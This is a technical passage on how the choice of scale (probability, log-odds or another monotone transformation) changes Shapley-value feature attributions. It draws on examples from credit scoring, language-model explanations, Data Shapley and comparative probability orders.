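The average probability and its log-odds are the same payoff on two scales, connected by a monotone transformation. The average log-odds is a different payoff, even though it is also measured in log-odds. For the loan applicant with x₁ = −0.2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of −0.2 if the analyst averages log-odds, but about +0.2 if the analyst averages probabilities and then takes log-odds, and both charts would be labeled "log-odds".

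SHAP users can easily end up with either one. Its general-purpose explainer has a link option, which does nothing by default. According to the SHAP documentation, setting the link to "logit" makes the program average in probability units and then give the explanation in "(more naturally additive) log-odds units". The tree explainer has a "raw" setting, which explains the log-odds themselves for a binary classifier built with XGBoost, so it averages in log-odds. It can also explain the probability or the log of the loss. Users can therefore already choose the scale, though those who accept the defaults may not notice that they have made a choice.

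The phrase "more naturally additive" also needs qualifying, because additivity depends on whether the logit is applied before or after averaging. In logistic regression with independent features, the average log-odds are exactly additive, but the log-odds of the average probability are not. For the same applicant, learning feature 1 raises the log-odds of the average probability by about 0.1 when feature 2 is unknown and by about 0.3 when feature 2 is known. Applying the logit after averaging doesn't undo the logistic curve, because averaging has already mixed predictions from different parts of the curve.

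Some models have an additive scale built in. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so each feature adds its own term to the log-odds, namely the log of how much more likely its value is in one class than in the other. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is then this term, multiplied by any weight the model gives the feature, minus the average of that product over the population. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce the Shapley values first. The model then adds them up and, for a yes-or-no outcome, can pass the total through the logistic curve to get a probability. The developer fixes the scale before training, so nobody needs to search for one afterwards. These scales are convenient, but they reflect how the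 model was built and may not be what its users care about.

### A test of the logit link

The main practical argument for log-odds is that the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) illustrates this with two redundant cues for the same prediction. Removing one might reduce the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a loss of more than a third, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943, so probability attributions can make the cue look almost irrelevant.

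Delaunay tested whether the logit link helps, using language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The features were the words of the input. Delaunay deleted absent words instead of averaging over replacements, so each coalition had exactly one prediction. The log-odds payoff was therefore a monotone transformation of the probability payoff, except that Delaunay limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the logarithm finite. This makes the study an unusually good test of the effect of changing the scale alone.

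The choice of scale can change a ranking. One input described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. On the probability scale, the word "droop" ranked fifth, behind "ambulance" and "emergency". On the log-odds scale, it ranked first, followed by "slurred" and "sudden". A doctor would probably prefer the log-odds ranking. Both rankings were estimated from a sample of the coalitions, however, so some of the difference may be sampling error.

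The choice of link made little difference over 100 inputs. Delaunay removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the prediction fell. For all six decision models in this part of the study, removing the words ranked highest by probability attributions reduced the probability slightly more, and removing those ranked highest by log-odds attributions reduced the log-odds about 1% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each method did best on the quantity it was explaining, as one would expect if each scale has its own correct attribution. A benchmark can therefore favour one scale by measuring success in that scale's units.

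Neither payoff was close to additive. On yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, the median weighted R² of the additive fit was 0.333 in log-odds and 0.028 in probability, so the fit missed about two-thirds of the variation in log-odds and nearly all of it in probability. Delaunay warns that the two figures can't be compared directly because the fits have different targets. Each R² is a share of the variation in its own payoff, and among probabilities near 0 or 1, log-odds vary a great deal while the probability hardly changes.

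The link had a clearer effect on interactions. Delaunay gave the models artificial rules, such as classifying a medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words, or only if it contained both. The interaction between the two words should be negative under an "either" rule, where they are redundant, and positive under a "both" rule. The table shows how often the analysis identified the right words and the right kind of rule.

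| Rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds work better for redundant words because they spread out probabilities near 1, where adding the second code word barely changes the probability. They work worse when both words are necessary, because most coalitions then have probabilities near 0, where log-odds magnify tiny differences. Under the "either" rules, single-word attributions identified the code words equally well on both scales.

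Delaunay suggests calculating the pair's dividend first, then using log-odds if it is negative and probability if it is positive. This is sensible advice for finding out what rule a model follows. But an analyst who already has a question about probabilities still needs to answer it in probabilities, even for a redundant pair.

### When the use determines the scale

The clearest case for the probability scale is forecasting totals. A bank that expects a default rate of 2% on 1,000 loans expects 20 defaults, and a feature that adds 0.01 to each borrower's probability of default adds 10 more. Adding log-odds across borrowers doesn't give an expected number of defaults. Kumar and Chandran therefore recommend the probability scale for estimating default rates. An analyst looking for the features that cause a model's errors would use the model's loss instead.

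Other questions are about evidence. Credit analysts have long used weight of evidence, which in its usual form compares how common a characteristic is among people who default and among people who don't. Sudjianto and Burakov adapt it to individual applicants. Their conditional weight of evidence is the change in the log-odds of default when an analyst who already knows the rest of an applicant's record learns one more characteristic. Suppose the default rate is 10% among applicants with the same other characteristics, and 20% among those who also match the applicant's use of credit cards. Learning about the card use raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so its conditional weight of evidence is ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81.

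This question determines whether to average before or after converting to log-odds, as well as which units to use. In the earlier example with log-odds of 0 and 4, 74% of the applicants who share the known characteristics would default, so someone who knows only those characteristics would put the log-odds of default at 1.05. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 2, which corresponds to a default rate of 88%, and no group of applicants in the example defaults at that rate.

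Conditional weights of evidence don't generally add up to the evidence in the whole record. If a record lists the same missed payment twice, each entry has a weight of 0, because the other already provides the information. Sudjianto and Burakov also define a version that averages over all the orders in which the characteristics could become known. These averages add up, because they are the Shapley values of the log-odds of the average probability. A model's attributions will match them if its probabilities are correct and the analyst uses conditional removal and averages the probabilities before converting to log-odds.

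Choosing a scale is harder for decisions. Kumar and Chandran recommend the decision scale when a bank uses its model to accept or reject applicants. That scale suits questions about approval rates, but it is less suitable for explaining to one applicant why the bank rejected them. In the two-feature model, an applicant with x₁ = −1.31 and x₂ = 0.3 has log-odds of −0.01 and just misses approval. The Shapley values for the decision are −0.52 and −0.15, so they attribute part of the rejection to feature 2, even though its value is above average and raised the score. This is because, given the first feature, there was a 38% chance that the second would be high enough for approval, and it fell just short. If x₁ were 0.01 higher, the bank would approve the loan, and the value for feature 2 would jump to +0.34. An applicant who received the first explanation might well try to lower feature 2.

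The law may require yet another kind of explanation. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them, and the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Its official interpretations describe several ways to select the reasons, including comparing the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore explain the difference between the applicant's score and the scores of people who passed, and state that conditional weight of evidence is not a legal reason for refusal. They measure the difference in log-odds because their model's score is in log-odds.

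Even then, the answer also depends on the comparison group. One applicant in their simulation had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, delinquency was the main reason for the lower score. Compared with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit became the main reason. The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of scale, so an analyst who reports only that the attributions are in log-odds has left out important information.

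Often there is no such use, for instance when a researcher only wants to know which features matter to a model. Some claims then make sense only for a stated scale. For the applicant with x₁ = −0.2, feature 2 helped on all three scales, so it is safe to say that it helped. But whether feature 1 helped or hurt, and which of the two mattered more, depends on the scale. A lender could exploit this by reporting whichever scale makes an awkward feature look harmless. Naming the scale before seeing the results prevents this, and reporting several scales lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice. The extra computation can be small, since Delaunay obtained both sets of attributions from the same model predictions.

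## Whether a change of scale can reverse ranks and signs

The loan applicant's first feature had opposite signs in log-odds and in probability, but those two payoffs averaged different quantities, so neither was an increasing function of the other. The SISR paper claims that, when payoffs are distorted, ordinary Shapley values generally "suffer severe rank and sign distortions", which SISR avoids. But if a payoff is an increasing function of a sum, as SISR assumes, and contains no noise, the distortion changes the sizes of the Shapley values but not their signs or order.

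### Why a distorted sum keeps its order

Suppose a payoff is exactly T-additive, so that v(S) = f( Σ γⱼ ), where the sum runs over the features in S and f, the inverse of T, is strictly increasing with f(0) = 0.

When feature i joins a coalition whose contributions add up to a, the payoff changes by f(a + γᵢ) − f(a). For every a, this change has the same sign as γᵢ, and it is 0 if γᵢ is 0. The Shapley value averages these changes with positive weights, so it also has the same sign as γᵢ.

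For ranks, Moretti and Tsoukiàs (2011), in *Ranking Sets of Possibly Interacting Objects Using Shapley Extensions*, give a convenient formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

The sum runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature, and each term compares adding i with adding j to the same coalition. If γᵢ is larger than γⱼ, then f(a + γᵢ) is larger than f(a + γⱼ) for every a, so every term is positive and feature i has the higher Shapley value. Features with equal contributions get equal Shapley values.

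Under SISR's model without noise, an irrelevant feature (γᵢ = 0) gets an ordinary Shapley value of exactly 0, so ordinary Shapley values filter out irrelevant features just as well as SISR does.

Noise weakens these results gradually. The weights in the formula add up to 1, so if every payoff is within ε of its T-additive value, φᵢ − φⱼ is off by at most 2ε. Two features whose Shapley values differ by more than 2ε must therefore be in the right order. The same limit applies to a single Shapley value, so a value more than 2ε from 0 must have the right sign.

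Any larger reversal has another cause, such as estimation from a sample of the coalitions or a payoff that no increasing transformation makes additive. The same is true of the reversals that She reports in housing, credit and diabetes data. An analyst can also use this argument to rule out an additive scale. If applying an increasing function to exact payoffs makes two features change places, no such scale exists, because if it did, both rankings would match the order of the γⱼ.

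### What happens to sizes and shares

Two features that contribute 1 and 3 on the additive scale have shares of 25% and 75%. The table shows their Shapley values after several distortions.

| f(x) | Payoffs of {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | Shapley values | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1, 1.73, 2 | 0.63, 1.37 | 32%, 68% |
| x | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 25%, 75% |
| x^1.5 | 1, 5.20, 8 | 1.90, 6.10 | 24%, 76% |
| x² | 1, 9, 16 | 4, 12 | 25%, 75% |
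| x³ | 1, 27, 64 | 19, 45 | 30%, 70% |
| x¹⁰ | 1, 59,049, 1,048,576 | 494,764, 553,812 | 47%, 53% |

Feature 2 stays ahead in every row, but its lead nearly disappears in the last one. With a power of 10, almost all of the payoff depends on having both features, and the Shapley value splits that part equally between them.

Squaring leaves the shares unchanged for any number of non-negative contributions. If the contributions sum to W, the squared payoff W² consists of γᵢ² for each feature and 2γᵢγⱼ for each pair. The Shapley value splits each pair's term equally between its two features, so feature i gets γᵢ² plus γᵢ times the sum of the other contributions, which equals γᵢW. Its share of W² is therefore γᵢ/W, the same as before squaring. So a strongly curved T is not, by itself, evidence that the ordinary Shapley shares are wrong, and an analyst has to calculate the effect of the particular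 curve.

A change of scale can have a more visible effect when contributions have mixed signs. If three features contribute 2.1, −2 and 3, and the payoff is f(x) = exp(x) − 1, where x is the sum of the contributions present, the Shapley values are about 33.0, −51.6 and 39.8. The signs and the order from highest to lowest are unchanged, but feature 2 goes from the smallest in absolute value to the largest. Most of feature 2's negative value comes from the case where it joins the other two, which lowers the payoff from 163.0 to 21.2 because the exponential is steepest where the sum is highest.

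Many charts sort features by absolute value, and such a chart would move feature 2 from last place to first. The order by absolute value can change only between a positive and a negative contribution. Among features with the same sign, the order by absolute value follows from the ordinary order, which the distortion preserves.

### The same theorem for training examples

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, apply the ranking argument to Data Shapley, where the players are training examples rather than features and a coalition's payoff is usually the validation accuracy of a model trained on it. Practitioners often keep the examples with the highest Shapley values and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the payoff, no method that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee better than random guessing about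 which of two subsets has the higher payoff.

The guarantee is stronger if the payoff is a monotonically transformed modular function, f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), where each example i has a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. "Modular" means additive, so this is a T-additive payoff, except that f may have flat stretches. The k examples with the highest Shapley values then form the best subset of size k, for every k. The proof compares adding i with adding j to the same coalition, as above.

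Real payoffs rarely have this form exactly, so Wang and colleagues measured how close the payoffs come to it. They fitted a neural network whose first layer calculates a weighted sum of the examples present. The remaining layers have no negative weights, so the predicted payoff can only increase with that sum. They trained the network on 40,000 subsets that they had already evaluated to estimate the Shapley values. The mean squared error was usually below 0.0001, but it can be small simply because accuracy varies little between subsets, so they divided it by the variance of the payoffs.

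For each dataset, Wang and colleagues created 200 noisy variants, each with a randomly chosen proportion of wrong labels between 0 and 50%. They then selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples by Shapley value and compared the result with the best and the average of many random subsets. Selections tended to be better for variants that the network fitted well, and varied widely in quality where the fit was poor. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for good selection. They caution that the measure is less reliable for comparing datasets from different domains.

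The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that an additive scale matters, because the variants of a dataset differ mainly in how many labels are wrong. A wrongly labelled example tends to worsen every model trained on it, which probably makes the payoffs easier to fit and the bad examples easier to find. On datasets without added noise, selecting by Shapley value was sometimes only slightly better than random selection and sometimes worse.

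Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of the best fit, but it is too loose to guarantee a good fit. As a share of the variance, the limit is (1 − c)/(1 − ρ²), where c is the correlation between the payoffs of two random subsets. The second subset is made from the first by adding or removing each example with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Because c cannot exceed ρ, the limit is always above one half.

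In a May 2026 follow-up, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues explain why accuracy often lacks an additive scale. They begin with a single validation example, for which the payoff is 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. They assume that each training example either never harms this prediction or never helps it. Each training example's Shapley value then has the right sign, because its nonzero marginal contributions all have the same sign.

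This assumption is weaker than that of Wang and colleagues. For example, suppose a model classifies an example correctly if its training data include both examples 1 and 2, or both examples 3 and 4. Adding a training example then never does harm, but a weighted sum with a cut-off cannot reproduce the payoff. In a test on one dataset, no training example violated the assumption in more than 0.16% of the sampled cases. This is encouraging, although most single additions probably leave a prediction unchanged, which would keep the rate low anyway.

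Tian and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, subsets that get the prediction right have a higher sum of Shapley values, on average, than subsets that get it wrong. They also bound how often a cut-off on this sum would misjudge a subset. The proof of the bound is less secure, because they treat the inclusion of different training examples as independent even after fixing whether the prediction is right. Fixing this generally makes the inclusions dependent.

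Averaging accuracy over many validation examples can leave the payoff with no additive scale. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three owners supply training data. Owners 1 and 2 each cover the same two-thirds of the validation set, and owner 3 covers the remaining third. For each third separately, the payoff is a sum with a cut-off. The overall payoff has no additive scale, because owner 2 would need a contribution of 0 to add nothing to owner 1, but owner 2 reaches 2/3 alone. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3. Shapley values therefore can't be used to choose owners 1 and 3, who together cover the whole set, over owners 1 and 2, who together cover only two-thirds. SAGE also averages over a dataset, so its payoff could lack an additive scale even if the payoff for every single instance had one.

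Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, calculates separate Shapley values for each validation example. For each example, it adds up the values of the selected training data and passes the total through a curve that flattens out, so further support for an already secure prediction adds little. It then sums the results across examples. NASH selected better subsets than ordinary Data Shapley throughout the main experiments, with and without added label noise. The transformation helps here because it is applied to each example before the results are combined. A single increasing function applied to the overall accuracy would leave owners 1 and 2 interchangeable and would still not make the payoff additive.

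### Reversals when no additive scale exists

Suppose feature 1 has a payoff of 1 alone, feature 2 has 0.1, and the two together have 0.95. Feature 2 raises the payoff by 0.1 when it is alone but lowers it by 0.05 when feature 1 is present, so its Shapley value is (0.1 − 0.05)/2 = 0.025. Applying the increasing transformation exp(5v) − 1 to each payoff v changes that Shapley value to about −16.1.

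For this payoff to be T-additive, γ₂ would have to be positive, because feature 2 raises the payoff on its own, and also negative, because feature 2 lowers the payoff when feature 1 is present. This is impossible, so the transformation has not damaged a correct answer here. The Shapley value averages the increase and the decrease, and the scale determines their relative sizes. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where the decrease occurs, far more than the bottom.

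Breaking the payoff into steps shows when a change of scale can reverse ranks and signs. Each payoff level defines a threshold game, in which a coalition gets 1 if its payoff reaches that level and 0 otherwise.

| Level | Coalitions that reach it | Feature 2's Shapley value | Step in v | Step in exp(5v) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | {1}, {1, 2} | 0 | 0.85 | 113.94 |
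| 1 | {1} | −1/2 | 0.05 | 32.83 |

A step is the distance from one level to the next, starting from 0. The transformation changes the steps but not the threshold games. On the original scale, multiplying feature 2's value in each threshold game by the matching step and adding the products gives 0.05 + 0 − 0.025 = 0.025. After the transformation, the same sum is 0.32 + 0 − 16.41, or about −16.1.

The same calculation works for any payoff. List all the distinct payoffs, including the 0 of the empty coalition, as u₀ < u₁ < … < uₘ, and let gₖ be the threshold game for level uₖ. For any increasing T,

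T(v(S)) = T(u₀) + Σ [ T(uₖ) − T(uₖ₋₁) ] × gₖ(S)

where k runs from 1 to m. The sum climbs from the lowest level to the payoff of S, one step at a time. Adding the same constant to every coalition does not affect Shapley values, so the additivity axiom gives

φᵢ(T(v)) = Σ [ T(uₖ) − T(uₖ₋₁) ] × φᵢ(gₖ)

Since T can be any strictly increasing function, the steps can be any positive numbers. Feature i therefore ranks at least as high as feature j under every T exactly when φᵢ(gₖ) ≥ φⱼ(gₖ) at every threshold. If the inequality fails at one threshold, a T that makes that step long enough and the others short enough will rank j above i. The rule for signs is the same, with 0 in place of φⱼ(gₖ). When the inequality holds at every threshold, an order that is strict under one T is strict under every T, because at least one threshold must contribute to the difference. A nonzero sign likewise stays nonzero.

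The part of this rule about ranks has a published precedent. In *Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues*, Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone (2013) split the payoff into the same two-level games and prove an equivalent condition for Shapley values to rank players in the order of their stand-alone payoffs on every scale. Their condition also covers the Banzhaf value and related rules, but their theorem does not address signs. The part about signs appears to be new, though it needs only the same argument.

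Lucchetti and colleagues also express the condition as stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare gambles. The comparison uses a random coalition S that contains neither i nor j, with the weights in Moretti and Tsoukiàs's formula as probabilities. Then i's rank above j is safe if, for every payoff level, S ∪ {i} is at least as likely to reach it as S ∪ {j}. For signs, the condition compares S ∪ {i} with S in the same way, but S is drawn using the weights in the Shapley value.

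### Which payoffs pass the test

The three-feature game of Fryer and colleagues, in which squaring the payoffs moved feature 1 from last place to first, fails the test. Its Shapley values are (0, 1/2, 1/2) at the threshold of 7 and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) at the threshold of 10. Feature 1 therefore ranks first exactly when the step from 7 to 10 is longer than the step from 0 to 7. Squaring changes the first of these steps from 3 to 51 and the second from 7 to 49.

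No strictly increasing T makes the taxi fare additive, but none can reverse the order of the passengers' Shapley values either. The fare's threshold games correspond to the three legs of the road, and on every leg passenger 3's Shapley value is at least as high as passenger 2's, which is at least as high as passenger 1's. An analyst who cares only about ranks may therefore not need an additive scale.

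In the taxi example, adding a passenger who lives farther away is never worse than adding one who lives nearer. Such consistency is enough to ensure that a change of scale cannot reverse the ranking, but it is not necessary. Moretti and Tsoukiàs give an example in which the coalitions, from best to worst, are {1, 2, 3}, {3}, {2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1}, {1, 2} and ∅. Feature 2 ranks above feature 1 when each is alone, but below it when each is combined with feature 3. Both {1, 3} and {2, 3} lie between {2} and {1}, so feature 2's disadvantage in the second comparison is always smaller than its advantage in the first, and it has the higher Shapley value on every scale.

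If {2} and {3} swap places in that list, which of features 2 and 3 ranks higher depends on the scale. Moretti and Tsoukiàs assign the coalitions payoffs of 16, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 0, which give features 1, 2 and 3 Shapley values of 4, 5.5 and 6.5. Raising the payoff of {2} from 9 to 15 keeps the list in the same order but changes the values to 3, 7.5 and 5.5, so feature 2 overtakes feature 3.

Threshold games also show how far a T-additive payoff's shares can move. If all contributions are positive, each threshold game is a weighted voting game, in which a coalition wins if its members' total weight reaches a quota. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that the Shapley values in such games can fluctuate sharply when the quota changes slightly. With weights of 1 and 3, the two features share the credit equally at quotas of 1 and 4, but feature 2 gets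 all of it at a quota of 3. Feature 1's share can therefore range from 0% to 50%, depending on the length of the steps.

Once the analyst has all the payoffs, checking the thresholds needs no further model evaluations. In the formula for φᵢ, the payoff v(S) has the coefficient (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d! if S contains i, and −|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! if it doesn't. The analyst lists the coalitions from highest payoff to lowest and keeps a running total of these coefficients. After each group of tied coalitions, the total is feature i's Shapley value in the corresponding threshold game. For ten features, this means sorting 1,024 numbers and going through them once for each feature.

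R² never falls when a feature joins, so a change of scale cannot reverse the signs, and only the ranks need checking. Signs are less secure when the payoff can fall. If a single coalition has the highest payoff, every feature outside it has a negative value at the top threshold and so cannot have a positive sign on every scale. A tiny error in one payoff can therefore make a feature fail the test. Whether the failure matters can be judged from the lengths of the steps.

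The decision tree for office occupancy illustrates this. Its lowest prediction was 0.01, with both features known. At the thresholds of 0.24 (neither known), 0.25 (only the hour) and 0.40 (only the light level), the Shapley values are:

| Feature | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Total on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −0.04 |
| Hour | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −0.19 |

The hour has a negative value on every scale. The light level's value is positive on any scale where the step from 0.25 to 0.40 is larger than the step from 0.01 to 0.24. Squaring the probabilities changes its value from −0.04 to 0.02. Log-odds stretch the lower step more, so the value stays negative, at about −1.4.

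## Whether an additive scale exists and whether data can identify it

An analyst who only needs a ranking can sometimes do without an additive scale, as with the taxi fare. But the shares that SISR reports describe contributions on such a scale, so they have no clear meaning if the scale does not exist and are partly arbitrary if many scales fit equally well.

### The order of coalitions decides whether a scale exists

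A strictly increasing T that makes the payoff additive exists exactly when each feature j can be given a weight γⱼ so that the coalitions' total weights put them in the same order as their payoffs, with the same ties. Given such weights, T can assign each payoff the total weight of its coalition, and any strictly increasing curve through these points makes the payoff additive. Conversely, if such a T exists, the features' contributions on its scale are weights that meet this condition.

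Bruno de Finetti studied the same problem in the 1930s, with events in place of coalitions. If someone can say which of any two events is more likely, are there probabilities that agree with all these judgements? As van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, recount, de Finetti conjectured that such probabilities exist if the judgements form a consistent ranking, no event ranks below the impossible one, and one further condition holds:

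X ranks no higher than Y exactly when X ∪ Z ranks no higher than Y ∪ Z

Here Z is any set that shares no elements with X or Y. For features, the condition means that adding the same new features to two coalitions must not change their order. Every additive scale meets this condition because the added features contribute the same weight to both totals. This argument still holds when contributions are negative, which is possible for payoffs but not for probabilities.

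The simplest violation of the condition is a feature that raises one coalition's payoff and lowers another's, as the light level did in the office-occupancy model. Geneticists call it sign epistasis when a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another. In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus drew a related distinction for memory experiments. Test scores rise with the strength of a memory along an unknown curve, so an interaction in the scores may come from the test rather than from memory. Psychologists call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation eliminates it. No such transformation exists when a condition helps one group and harms another.

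### The secret holder

A payoff can violate de Finetti's condition even if adding a feature never lowers it. One example is what Fryer and colleagues call the "secret holder" payoff, the three-feature game in which squaring the payoffs moved feature 1 from last place to first. Feature 1 acts much like a suppressor variable in a regression, improving the result without predicting the outcome on its own.

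| Features added to | Payoff with feature 1 | Payoff with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| Feature 3 | 10 | 7 |

For T to make this payoff additive, the first row requires γ₁ < γ₂ and the second requires γ₁ > γ₂. No strictly increasing T can satisfy both. The stand-alone payoff of feature 1 also rules out such a T. Since v({1}) = 0 and T(0) = 0, γ₁ would have to be 0, but then adding feature 1 to {2} could not raise the payoff from 7 to 10.

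SISR's fitting program can nevertheless achieve a perfect fit, because it allows T to be flat in places and lets coalitions with equal payoffs take different transformed values. If each feature contributes 1, the coalitions with a payoff of 0 have sums of 0 and 1, those with a payoff of 7 have sums of 1, 1 and 2, and those with a payoff of 10 have sums of 2, 2 and 3. No coalition has a larger sum than a coalition with a higher payoff, so the error is 0. An analyst who looked only at the error would conclude that the three features contribute equally and do not interact.

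### Why de Finetti's condition is not enough

In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved de Finetti's conjecture with an order on five elements. Christian, Conder and Slinko, in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings*, present a version that contains these four comparisons:

| Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Total weight of each under (2, 4, 5, 7, 10) |
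|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | {4} | 7 |
| {1, 4} | {2, 3} | 9 |
| {3, 4} | {1, 5} | 12 |
| {2, 5} | {1, 3, 4} | 14 |

Features 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each of the first two columns, and features 2 and 5 appear once in each, so the two columns have the same total under any weights. If the weights reproduced the order, the left-hand coalition would weigh less in every row, and the left column would have a lower total. No weights can therefore reproduce the order. The weights in the last column come as close as possible, because they agree with every other comparison in the order and produce ties in these four rows.

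The conflict appears only when all four comparisons are considered together. An almost additive payoff can also produce this order. For example, the payoff can be the sum of the feature weights (2, 4, 5, 7, 10), with ties broken by a tiny amount in the directions shown, and in the same direction when the same features are added to both sides. No strictly increasing T makes this payoff additive, although the sum of the weights approximates it very closely.

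The condition that de Finetti needed, known as the cancellation condition, rules out every conflict of this type. Dana Scott gave it an algebraic form in 1964. It applies to any two equally long lists of coalitions, possibly with repeats, in which each feature appears as often in one list as in the other. If each coalition in the first list ranks no higher than its partner in the second, then every pair must be tied. Any ranking that comes from an additive scale satisfies this condition, because the two lists have the same total weight. The condition also guarantees that an additive scale exists, because if no weights satisfied the finite set of inequalities that the ranking imposes, some of those inequalities could be added together to produce a contradiction. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that the proof relies on general results from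 linear algebra or linear programming.

*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2011) reports that de Finetti's condition guarantees exact weights for up to four elements. With five, some orders that satisfy the condition have no exact weights, but there are always weights that at worst turn a strict comparison into a tie. SISR's program accepts such ties, so it could fit all these orders without error. With six elements, some orders have no weights even if ties are allowed. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) cites a computer search that found 5,202 such orders.

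Few of the possible payoff orders have an exact additive scale. Suppose payoffs always rise when a feature joins, no two are equal, and the features are numbered by their stand-alone payoffs. Three features then allow eight orders of the coalitions, and summing one weight per feature can produce only two of them. Four features allow 70,016 orders, of which such sums can produce only 14, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*. Real payoffs don't come from a random draw of orders, and SISR needs only an approximate fit. Still, payoffs that rise as features join don't guarantee that a suitable T exists.

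### Many sets of weights can fit the same order

When an additive scale does exist, the payoffs may not determine the features' shares. Suppose two uncorrelated features have R² values of 0.3 and 0.1 alone and 0.4 together. The payoff is already additive, and the Shapley values split it 75% to 25%. But if T can be any increasing function, many other splits fit exactly:

| Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 | T(0.1) | T(0.3) | T(0.4) |
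|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

*T is scaled so that the full payoff becomes 1.*

In general, if v({1, 2}) > v({1}) > v({2}) > 0, the data show that both γⱼ are positive and that γ₁ is larger, but any values that meet these conditions fit. Feature 1's share can therefore lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, and more accurate payoffs would not narrow this range. The contributions on the original scale, βⱼ, are fixed because they equal the stand-alone payoffs of 0.3 and 0.1. The uncertainty affects the γⱼ, whose shares appear in She's charts.

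With three features, the weights (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9) both produce this order:

∅, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}

The first set gives the features shares of 14%, 29% and 57%, and the second gives 8%, 23% and 69%. Christian and colleagues show that three comparisons determine the whole order of coalitions: feature 1 ranks above the empty coalition, feature 2 ranks above feature 1, and feature 3 ranks above the other two together. The shares that satisfy these comparisons form a triangle with corners at (0%, 0%, 100%), (0%, 50%, 50%) and (25%, 25%, 50%). Every point inside the triangle fits with a strictly increasing T, but points on the edges may need a T that is flat in places.

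How wide the range is depends on the order. The only other order that weights can produce for three features has {1, 2} above {3}:

| Position of feature 3 | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 | Share of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above {1, 2} | 0–25% | 0–50% | 50–100% |
| Below {1, 2} | 0–33% | 25–50% | 33–50% |

Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011) describe the general case in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*. The sets of weights that fit an order form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and any average of two sets that fit also fits. The region is usually smaller when there are more features. For seven features, OEIS lists 214,580,603 orders that weights can produce, so the average region covers less than one part in 200 million of the possible weights. This average can be misleading when one feature's payoff exceeds that of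 all the others together. In an order like the one above, that feature's share can lie anywhere from 50% to 100%, however many weaker features there are.

Exact ties can remove the uncertainty. If two features have the same positive stand-alone payoff and a third feature alone has the same payoff as the pair, the weights must be proportional to (1, 1, 2). Slinko notes that an order without ties cannot determine the weights uniquely. R² values estimated from data rarely tie exactly, so an analyst will usually have a range of possible shares, though it may be narrow.

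### What recovers the curve in the powers-of-two simulation

In She's first simulation, where each feature's contribution is double the previous one's, SISR recovered the true curves even though many other weights would have fitted equally well. Its loss is the same for all of these weights, so the starting point and the path the program takes from there must determine which ones it returns.

The published procedure multiplies small payoffs by 10,000 to get its initial transformed values, which serve as targets for the sums of the contributions γ. Because γ must have length 1, these sums fall far short of the targets. Each feature's initial contribution is therefore proportional to the weighted sum of the targets for all coalitions that contain it. The full coalition contains every feature and has ten times the largest other weight, so all features start with nearly equal contributions.

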